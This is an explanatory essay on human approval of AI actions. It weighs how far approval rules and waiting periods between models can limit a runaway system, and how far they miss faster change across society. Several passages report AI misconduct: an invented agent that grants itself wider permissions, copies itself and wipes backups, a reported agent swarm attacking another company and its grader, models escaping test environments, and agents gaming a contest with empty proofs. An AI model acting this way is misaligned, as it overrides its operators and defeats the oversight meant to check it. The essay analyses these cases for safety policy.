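# Human approval of AI actions: limiting one runaway system versus limiting the speed of change in society

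## Two ways AI can move too fast for people

Human approval of AI actions is a safety measure that requires an AI system to get a person's consent before it takes certain steps. Developers build it into AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a long series of actions to complete a task. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Supporters often present approval rules as a remedy for AI that moves too fast, but "too fast" can mean either that one system acts before people can stop it or that AI changes society faster than people can adapt. Two invented cases show the difference.

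In the first case, an engineer asks an agent one evening to cut the cost of her company's servers, and goes home. The agent reads the billing records, shuts down machines that look idle, gives itself wider permissions when a request fails, and starts forty copies of itself to finish sooner. By morning it has taken about nine thousand steps. One of the idle-looking machines held the only copy of the customer backups, and the agent wiped it shortly after 2 a.m., when nobody was watching to object.

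In the second case, a country has 40,000 bookkeepers, and within two years nearly all of them adopt an AI system that drafts ledgers and tax filings. They read every entry before it goes out, and the accounts become slightly more accurate. Each bookkeeper can now serve five times as many clients. Lower fees double demand, but meeting it takes only 16,000 bookkeepers. Firms stop taking trainees, while colleges keep teaching the old syllabus and tax inspectors keep looking for the mistakes that tired humans make. Although a person approved every entry, nobody was ever asked to decide whether the profession should change in this way.

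The agent in the first case is a runaway system, meaning an AI system, or a line of systems each building the next, that acts or improves faster than its overseers can understand and stop it. The bookkeepers' case is a small part of society-wide acceleration, in which a whole society changes faster than its people, laws and institutions can adjust. Whether this does damage depends on the society's adaptation capacity, the amount of change it can absorb in a given time without lasting harm. If the same fall in the number of bookkeepers had been spread over thirty years, it might have happened through ordinary retirement.

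Something like the first case has already happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents from Anthropic's rival OpenAI attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei grants that nobody was harmed and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same disposition.

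### What counts as approval

Approval is one form of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. A human-in-the-loop requirement is stricter because it forbids an AI system from taking a given kind of step until a person has approved it.

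The operator is the person who directs the system and approves its steps. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who use an AI system for a task from the people who oversee it. In their hospital example, a radiologist uses a tool that flags possible bleeding on a brain scan, and a senior radiologist audits the results. With agents, the two roles tend to merge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user who gives an agent its task now also decides whether to approve its actions.

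The same paper traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several older fields, which explains why people use it so loosely. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm, while in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is there to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the phrase also covers people who label data or give feedback for training, even though the finished system doesn't have to wait for them before it acts.

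In the strictest arrangement, the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action and asks the operator to confirm it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this pre-execution approval. In practice, designers require approval only for some actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent always ask before an irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending an email or making a purchase, but generally not before reading a file or searching the web. There is also more reason to ask when an action has a high cost, affects other people or is of an unfamiliar kind. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a survey of public specifications for coding agents, found human approval in 36 percent of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, involved money, or affected live or external systems.

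An operator can also approve a batch of work, either by reading a plan and releasing everything in it or by looking over finished work and accepting it whole. Batch size is the amount of AI work that one approval releases, from a single command to a month of programming. A known weakness of approving plans is that users can trust plausible-looking ones too readily. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites an experiment in which this happened and concludes that the human check belongs on the irreversible step itself.

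In the loosest arrangement, called "human-on-the-loop" in the literature, a person supervises the system and can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as on the loop if the process produces a decision when nobody interferes and the person can prevent, change or override that decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate the difference between being in the loop and on the loop with clinical trials. A researcher who reviews an AI system's selection of trial candidates is in the loop. A person is on the loop when a system handles most reports of minor side effects alone and flags the ones it cannot interpret. *AI and Human Oversight* also describes a "human-in-command" role for people who hold ultimate authority over what a system is for.

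An AI system that needs approval to act must wait whenever the person overseeing it is away, while a supervised system keeps working without her. Many products combine the two by letting the agent run freely until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it stop and call a person. The agent therefore waits only in situations its designers foresaw.

### Why approval also sets a pace

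A person needs time to read a request, understand it and decide. If an operator works eight hours a day and spends four minutes on each request, she can decide at most 120 requests a day, however fast the system works. If each approval releases one step, the system can take at most 120 approved steps a day. This limit on the system's speed is a per-operator pace cap.

The figure depends on batch size. If each approval releases a plan of fifty steps, the same operator makes the same number of approvals in eight hours but lets through 6,000 steps, fifty times as many. Each step gets a little under five seconds of her attention.

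Engineers mostly see this limit as a drawback. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) rules out continuous human involvement because it would cancel the efficiency gains of automation, and Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that review can delay urgent decisions in emergency medicine. For someone who fears a runaway system, the delay is a large part of approval's value.

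AI companies are already reaching the limit in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. In one month Claude delivered over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic expects its staff to move from writing code to reviewing it, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude's output.

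The cap holds only while the operator actually makes the decisions. If she clicks "approve" after two seconds, most of the delay is gone, even though she still consents to every step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns auditors that where approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than it should be under the written policy. The paper therefore calls for evidence of how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also describes a test in which testers send reviewers wrong proposals to see whether they notice, and block those proposals before they can take effect.

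### Four kinds of speed

The worry behind both invented cases is older than the current agents. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in 2024 in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument is that advanced AI may bring very rapid change, while people need time to make choices that are better than random, to notice problems while they are small, and to prepare for the ones they foresee. On this view, human involvement becomes negligible if events move fast enough, and a future that humans have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards.

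The wiki illustrates the point with a car. Even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. A companion page by AI Impacts uses Tetris, a video game in which blocks fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the player loses.

Grace and her co-authors note that the argument works with several versions of speed, and they list four:

- AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace.
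- Developers produce new AI systems much faster than earlier technologies of similar impact arrived.
- AI systems produce other new technologies, such as weapons, much faster than before.
- Technological change alters society much faster than before.

AI Impacts also lists objections to its argument. AI may not speed up progress more than other kinds of technology do. Deliberate steering may never have mattered much to whether civilisations survive. AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. The argument also seems to justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, many of which did not deserve it. These objections concern existential risk, but society-wide acceleration can do lasting harm well short of that, so someone who rejects the argument may still worry about the bookkeepers.

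An approval step directly limits how fast an AI system can act, because the system must wait for a person's decision before carrying out an action it proposes. If the engineer's agent had needed her consent before wiping a machine, the backups would have been safe at least until she responded.

Approval does less to limit how fast other technologies arrive. A rule can require a chemist to approve each experiment that an AI system designs, which slows that chemist's laboratory but doesn't limit the number of laboratories or how many new materials and weapons reach the world in a year. Approval does even less to limit the pace of social change, because it requires a proposed action and a person with the authority to refuse it, and a change such as the decline of a profession has neither. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as applying to the use of an AI system for a specific task, and they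 treat it as one part of risk management because it cannot address every risk.

### When AI builds AI

The speed of AI development is the mixed case, because AI systems now do part of the development. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) describes the full form as a closed loop in which version one of a model produces a more capable version two, which produces version three, with the improvements growing each round. Such a series of models could become a runaway system even if no single model did anything as dramatic as wiping a server.

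Writers use the term differently, and the difference affects what an approval rule could stop. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June 2026 that this had not yet happened. Three months later Amodei used the same words for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, which does not contradict Anthropic's statement.

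Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, offers a way to tell them apart in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Weak recursion, in his terms, is when a technology is a key input to better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron. Strong recursion is when a technology plans and builds its successor on its own, which as far as he knows has never happened. He applies the distinction to a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying, which would make the doubling weak recursion.

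If a human-in-the-loop requirement covered the development of new models, and people followed it in substance, it would rule out full recursive self-improvement by definition, because a person would always take part. It would still allow the weak form, in which people direct and approve the work and the models improve faster than before. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei judged by late November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might in the near future.

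Proposals for dealing with that prospect go beyond approval. One is a fixed waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Another is frontier pacing, which would deliberately slow the improvement of the most capable models. Neither depends on how fast any one operator reads, and neither does an aggregate limit, which applies to a total, such as all AI use in a sector, instead of to each user.

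Whether society needs such measures in addition to human approval depends on whether pacing each operator can deal with a runaway system and still leave society-wide acceleration unchecked. People on several sides of the debate assume or deny this without stating it. In the bookkeepers' country, every operator kept within her own limit, but the effect on the profession as a whole also depended on how many operators there were and how much work each approval released.

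## The case that human approval stops a runaway system

A system can outrun its overseers only if it can take many steps in a row that nobody can refuse. The engineer's agent took such steps all night, but under an approval rule it would have stopped at its first request and waited until morning.

The case for approval rests on a default, which is that the system does not act unless an operator consents. She can stop it by doing nothing, so she doesn't have to be as quick or as clever as the system. Someone who only supervises a system has to notice the trouble, understand it and act in time.

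The case for human approval is even stronger for recursive self-improvement, where gains compound and the danger comes more from the number of rounds than from any single round. If a person must approve each new model before it may work on its successor, four approvals a year allow at most four rounds a year, even if the models could complete forty. This limit holds however capable the models become, as long as the system cannot proceed without approval and the person giving it actually makes the decision.

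### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Devlerden yapay zekaya "acil" fren çağrısı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says the swarm had around 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages over unauthorised channels. It also mentions three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into the live systems of outside organisations. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments throughout the summer.

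The July attack changed opinion among the people who build these systems. Amodei writes that proposals to slow AI made little sense to him in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of agents. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. He was also convinced by how drastically AI progress had sped up since the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement.

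In principle, an approval rule would have covered the attack, because breaking into another company's systems is the kind of step a designer would reserve for a person. In practice, though, a test like this is meant to measure what agents do on their own, and a person confirming every step would spoil the measurement. Designers also write approval rules for the actions they expect, and people who believe a test environment is sealed have little reason to write one for actions outside it.

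A stricter designer could block all contact with the outside world until a person allows it. This would have prevented the attack if the block had held. But the block is software, as were the barriers that models got past that summer, so an approval step is only as strong as whatever makes the system wait for it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer who runs coding agents every day, gives a small example in which one of the agents twice broke a rule written in capital letters. The programmer concluded that a written rule is only a request and that a restriction has to be built into the code.

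Where the mechanism works, approval has an advantage over supervision. A supervisor who spent thirty seconds on each of the 70,000 messages would have needed about 73 eight-hour days to read them, and an approval rule would have made the agents wait that long.

Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts a Google DeepMind experiment that shows how supervision can fail when agents are fast. Researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed the cheating and complained, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and the organisers read the complaints only after it was over.

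The experiment ran in an isolated system, so the researchers could safely let it continue. It had monitoring, a channel for complaints and a full record, but none of these helped in time. If each proof had needed a person's approval before it earned credit, the trick would have earned nothing until somebody looked. That person would also have needed some mathematical skill and a fair amount of patience to recognise an empty proof.

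### When approval becomes a habit

People can lose patience when their job is mostly to approve requests. They also tend to accept a machine's proposal too readily, even when there is evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Many coding agents have a setting that approves their requests automatically, and a user who has confirmed several hundred harmless commands has an obvious reason to turn it on.

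How many harmful steps approval stops depends heavily on the operator's attention, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that the operator decides 120 requests a day. She sees a harmful one about every eight working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. If she catches nine in ten, she approves a harmful step about once every 83 working days. If boredom reduces this to one in two, she approves one about every 17 working days. If she switches to automatic approval, the limit of 120 requests a day disappears too, and an agent that takes 9,000 steps while she sleeps will carry out about nine harmful ones.

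A defender of approval can reply that a single bad step is an accident, while a runaway takes a series of them. Suppose a system can escape control only through ten harmful steps, each of which needs approval, and the operator catches half of all harmful requests. The chance that all ten get through is (1/2)^10, or slightly less than one in a thousand. Even a mediocre reviewer is therefore very likely to stop a long chain of bad steps, but she could easily miss a single irreversible one, such as wiping the backups.

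The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that her mistakes are unrelated. The same tired person makes all ten decisions, and once she has accepted the first few steps of a plan, she is likely to see the rest as routine. A system that has learned from human approval may have learned to write requests that people approve. If she has turned on automatic approval, all ten steps go through.

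Employers can reduce the problem by giving different steps to different reviewers, or by planting wrong proposals to see who notices, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. They can also require approval only for the most important steps. For AI development, that could mean a single decision for each new model. Reviewers won't get bored by a decision they make four times a year, but each approval covers everything the new model will do to help build its successor. No reviewer can check all of that work in advance, and people need time to learn what the model is like before they let it work on the next one.

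### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit comes closest to a compulsory pause in the self-improvement loop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, quotes the passage on the speed limit at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

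Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. One end is work that AI companies have done for years, such as using a model to make the calculations on their chips more efficient or to write code that filters training data. The other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors "all without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks any company that tried this would be acting dangerously.

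The word "understanding" matters because a company could have a manager approve each new model without grasping how the last one built it. There would be some human intervention, but the overseers would still have lost track of the process. A law that banned only the full form would need inspectors to decide how much human involvement is enough, and companies would have an incentive to provide only the minimum.

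Under the waiting period, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. The rule would apply however closely people directed the research, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Inspectors would have to check what the model worked on and when, which is easier than judging how well somebody understood the research.

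Even so, a waiting period can end without anyone having decided anything, so it becomes a form of approval only if someone has the power to say no at the end of it. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei would give the government that power. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment every time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and the government could block either if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

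The law would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of the essay. There is a good reason for the exemption: safety researchers would have the newest model to themselves for two or three months before anybody could use it to make models more capable. But the line between safety work and capability work would be difficult to draw, because a researcher who works out why a model cheats on programming tasks makes it safer and probably a better programmer too.

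Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls his company's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and says the company may lengthen the delay.

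The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. It compares the 14-day rule to the instruction the coding agent ignored, but on the scale of a whole company.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but would change what happens during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model may help to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help developers improve alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend) over repeated rounds. Many more people would see how the model behaves before it helped to build the next one.

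Under Patel's amendment, a model with weak safeguards would also have to wait longer before working on its successor. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic recently held back the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough. Under the amendment, those models also could not have worked on their successors until 90 days after the filters improved.

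### How much a wait slows the loop

An example with invented numbers shows why a wait could matter. Suppose a company needs 30 days to build each generation of its model, each generation is 1.3 times as capable as the last, and work on the next one stops during the wait. A wait of w days makes each cycle 30 + w days long, so capability grows by a factor of 1.3^(365/(30 + w)) in a year. With no wait, the company completes about twelve cycles and capability grows 24-fold. With a 14-day wait, capability grows 9-fold, and with a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, it grows 2.5-fold.

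The effect is larger if better models also build their successors faster. Suppose the 30-day build time shrinks by the same factor of 1.3 with every generation. The second build then takes 23 days and the third takes 18. With no wait for approval, the total build time never exceeds 130 days, however many generations there are, so the formula gives unlimited growth by day 130. In reality, a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take would prevent this. With a fixed wait, the formula no longer gives unlimited growth in a finite time, because the wait doesn't shrink as the models improve.

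| Wait after each model | Cycles in a year, 30-day builds | Growth in a year, 30-day builds | Growth in a year, builds that speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 24-fold | Unlimited by day 130 |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 9-fold | 84-fold |
| 75 days | 3.5 | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |

With the 75-day wait, faster building makes almost no difference, because the company spends most of each cycle waiting. The 14-day wait is too short to have this effect, and growth is still very fast.

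The wait limits the number of cycles but not the gain from each. A company that can make only three or four new models a year has a reason to put more into each one. If it raised the gain per generation from 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold, capability would grow about 5-fold in a year despite the 75-day wait, twice as much as before.

Amodei has compared the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. A control rod absorbs some of the neutrons, so each split causes fewer new ones. The waiting period instead lengthens the time between generations and leaves the gain per generation unchanged. Reactors have a similar delay. Under one percent of the neutrons emerge seconds or longer after the atom splits, and without this delay the reaction could change too quickly for anyone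 to control it with rods. Operators can also shut the reactor down by pushing the rods all the way in. A wait that always ends on schedule can't stop the AI loop in this way, which is another reason the power to extend the wait or refuse approval matters.

The illustration probably overstates the effect of the waiting period, because real companies would keep working during it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Research continues during each wait, using the best model that has already completed its own. Under the 60-day rule, that model is always 60 days out of date but only slightly worse than the new one.

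Lifland gets similar results from his group's modelling. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Both analyses depend on the same group's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other.

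The wait therefore achieves more the further each model is ahead of the one before. If the gap is small, the company can use the older model in the meantime and loses little, but if the new model can do research that the older one could not do at all, the company has to wait for it, and the result is closer to the illustration.

Both estimates fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei said he wanted in September. He argued that this time, if researchers used it to work on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that his pacing proposals, in their current form, would not provide the time he asked for. He also has other measures in mind, including capability thresholds that could block a model's training or deployment. An agency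 could extend the wait well beyond 90 days, and Lifland would make it longer from the start.

### Waiting while rivals do not

Anthropic has so far adopted its 14-day wait alone. In the simple illustration, its models would be 9 times as capable after a year as at the start, while those of an identical rival that never waited would be 24 times as capable. If the forecasters are right, the wait would set Anthropic back only a few weeks. But a wait that hardly slows a company also does little to prevent a runaway, and a longer, more useful wait would put a company that adopted it alone further behind.

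Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts talented people who care about it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. He says that when people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that it also works to some extent for companies that are behind, which weakens the argument that a careful company has to stay in the lead.

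According to Diario TI, he thinks a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, so companies should be required to comply, as they are in aviation and medicine, instead of being left to follow an example. The wait would then delay all the American frontier companies by about the same amount, and none would fall behind another by observing it.

Outsiders need to be able to check that a company has waited. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company was sincere and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

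Tech Trenches has the same doubt about another November measure, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The blog points out that nobody outside saw the original schedule. It also notes that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, listed a delay of "more than a month" among its risk factors. The blogger accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, but doubts that the company lost much by it. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the research that makes models more capable continues during the delay.

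Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who could see which models worked on which projects could confirm a 14-day wait fairly easily. How much this helps depends largely on what evaluators may publish. According to Diario TI, when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

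American law cannot make Chinese developers wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company recognising when it should stop, despite having a great deal of money at stake. He estimates that American laboratories are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a delay of a few months would still leave them ahead.

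Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume the work as slowly as the United States could without losing.

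## The case that society-wide speed is a danger approvals miss

Even if the waiting period worked perfectly and no AI system ever acted faster than its overseers could check, the bookkeepers would still have lost most of their profession. Change can do harm just by happening faster than people can correct the mistakes it causes.

Societies correct most of their mistakes late, because somebody has to notice that a new practice does harm, persuade others, and then change a law, a syllabus or a habit. Suppose a country adopts 20 important new uses of AI a year, a quarter of them do some lasting harm, and people take eight years on average to recognise and fix each harm. At any time the country has 5 × 8 = 40 uncorrected mistakes. If adoption becomes ten times faster and the delay stays the same, the number rises to 400.

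Even that assumes society's institutions can handle the extra work. If they can fix only ten mistakes a year, they can keep up with five a year, but with fifty a year the backlog grows by forty every year.

Approval does not shorten the delay. An operator can refuse a step if she can see its harm, but each ledger a bookkeeper approves is fine on its own.

### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events speed up too, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations,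 later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Faster machines do not make people think or learn faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. To show this mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version, in which the technology of the last century arrives at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

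They think AI could cause something like this. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI systems came to do as much research as people, and the trends of early 2025 continued, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Each year, better efficiency would let the same hardware run ten times as many AI researchers, and the amount of hardware would grow 2.5-fold. The speed-up would be uneven, since mathematics can advance by reasoning alone while drug development has to wait for trials. The estimate also depends on AI becoming able to replace human researchers.

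According to a post on the forum LessWrong announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, once AI can replace researchers, a century of progress in a decade is likely even without recursive self-improvement. If so, a law that stopped AI systems from building their successors might delay when AI can replace researchers, but it would not prevent the acceleration that follows.

Requiring scientists to approve every experiment might slow discovery, but it would not give a president more time to think about the resulting weapons. People ordered every major step of the Cuban missile crisis, and it was still dangerous, partly because they had so little time to understand one another.

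### The same technology at two speeds

The bookkeepers' case shows how pace alone can change the amount of lasting damage. AI leaves 24,000 of them without work. Suppose the country can retrain 3,000 a year, and that each year a tenth of those still waiting give up and never work again. If the jobs disappear over thirty years, 800 people a year need retraining, and nobody waits. If they disappear over two years, 12,000 people a year need retraining, and about 5,200, more than a fifth of the total, give up before they get it. Both cases end with the same technology and the same number of bookkeeping jobs.

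In *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, builds an economic model around this kind of queue. He fixes i, the share of routine jobs that AI eventually takes over, and varies only κ, the speed of adoption. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest in the middle. At its peak, the share of the working-age population losing jobs each year is iκ/4. If i is 40 percent, 2 percent of working-age people lose their jobs in the worst year at a speed of 0.2, and 4 percent do at a speed of 0.4, although the eventual total is the same.

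Displaced workers in the model either retrain or leave the labour force for good. They are more likely to leave when the queue is long or when so many others have trained for the same jobs that wages in those jobs have fallen. Levy Yeyati's congestion index divides the number of newly displaced workers by the number the retraining system can place in the same period. The system is falling behind when the index is above 1. For the bookkeepers, the index would be 4 at the fast pace and about 0.27 at the slow one.

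In one set of calculations, fast adoption leaves 16.5 percent of the working-age population out of work in the long run, compared with 8.5 percent under slow adoption. By then, everyone without a job has permanently given up looking for one. Wages are lower under fast adoption for about the first 33 years, but they end about five percentage points higher because fewer people compete for work. A government that looked only at wages could conclude that the faster transition had gone better.

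Levy Yeyati argues that the best speed of adoption is above zero, because slow adoption delays the gains in output, but below the speed firms would choose. A firm that replaces its clerks lengthens the queue for retraining that other firms' clerks face, but bears none of the harm. He still rejects a speed limit as the main remedy. Better retraining raises the speed a society can bear, so he would expand retraining first and then let adoption accelerate. If the country in the bookkeeper example could retrain 6,000 people a year instead of 3,000, only about 2,200 would give up, even though the jobs would disappear just as fast.

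Human approval has no direct role in this model. It could matter indirectly if checking AI's work took so long that firms needed more staff or saw less reason to adopt the technology. That would protect some jobs, but only by making AI less useful.

The Inter-American Development Bank also issued *Too Fast to Adjust* as a peer-reviewed working paper in April 2026, but the paper's model is theoretical, and Levy Yeyati leaves the empirical test to later work. Some of its assumptions favour its conclusion. The main version leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create and most of the wage gains from higher output. In an extension, the case for slowing adoption weakens when new tasks appear quickly.

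The mechanism has some historical support. Levy Yeyati cites research on American towns exposed to Chinese imports, where jobs and wages stayed depressed for more than a decade and many people left the labour force permanently. By contrast, Sarah O'Connor notes in a column carried by the Peruvian newspaper Gestión that the share of Britons working in farming and mining fell from over 14 percent in 1920 to almost 1 percent in 2016. In many declining occupations, older workers retired and young people went elsewhere. The two episodes differ in more than speed, however, because the American losses were concentrated in particular places and workers had trouble moving.

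### When separate harms meet

A backlog of mistakes is more dangerous if the mistakes can make one another worse. Forty mistakes form 780 possible pairs, while four hundred form 79,800. Most pairs are harmless, but ten times as many mistakes create about a hundred times as many chances for a bad combination.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that such combinations could threaten civilisation. She distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. An accumulative one builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

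In her account, harms compound in several ways. One AI system's mistake can become another's input, and the error grows as it spreads. A disturbance can also reinforce itself, as when citizens resist increased government surveillance and their resistance prompts more of it. Each disruption also leaves society less able to deal with the next.

She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, too quickly for workers to move into new ones. Deepfakes have made people distrust the news, and homes are full of poorly secured devices. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people riot, and disinformation from before the blackout makes it harder to restore order. A world with plenty of jobs and a trusted press might have survived the same attack.

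Kasirzadeh's definition does not require the disruptions to come quickly. Societies repair themselves, and her diagram of an accumulative catastrophe includes partial recoveries. Pace matters because it affects whether they finish one repair before the next disruption begins.

Approval would interrupt some of these chains, because fewer errors would spread if a person had to check one system's output before another system acted on it. It would do little about propaganda or mass surveillance, because the people who order these things would approve them. It also wouldn't help workers whose jobs disappeared, since their employers chose to automate.

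Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her mechanism could still explain serious damage well short of an existential catastrophe.

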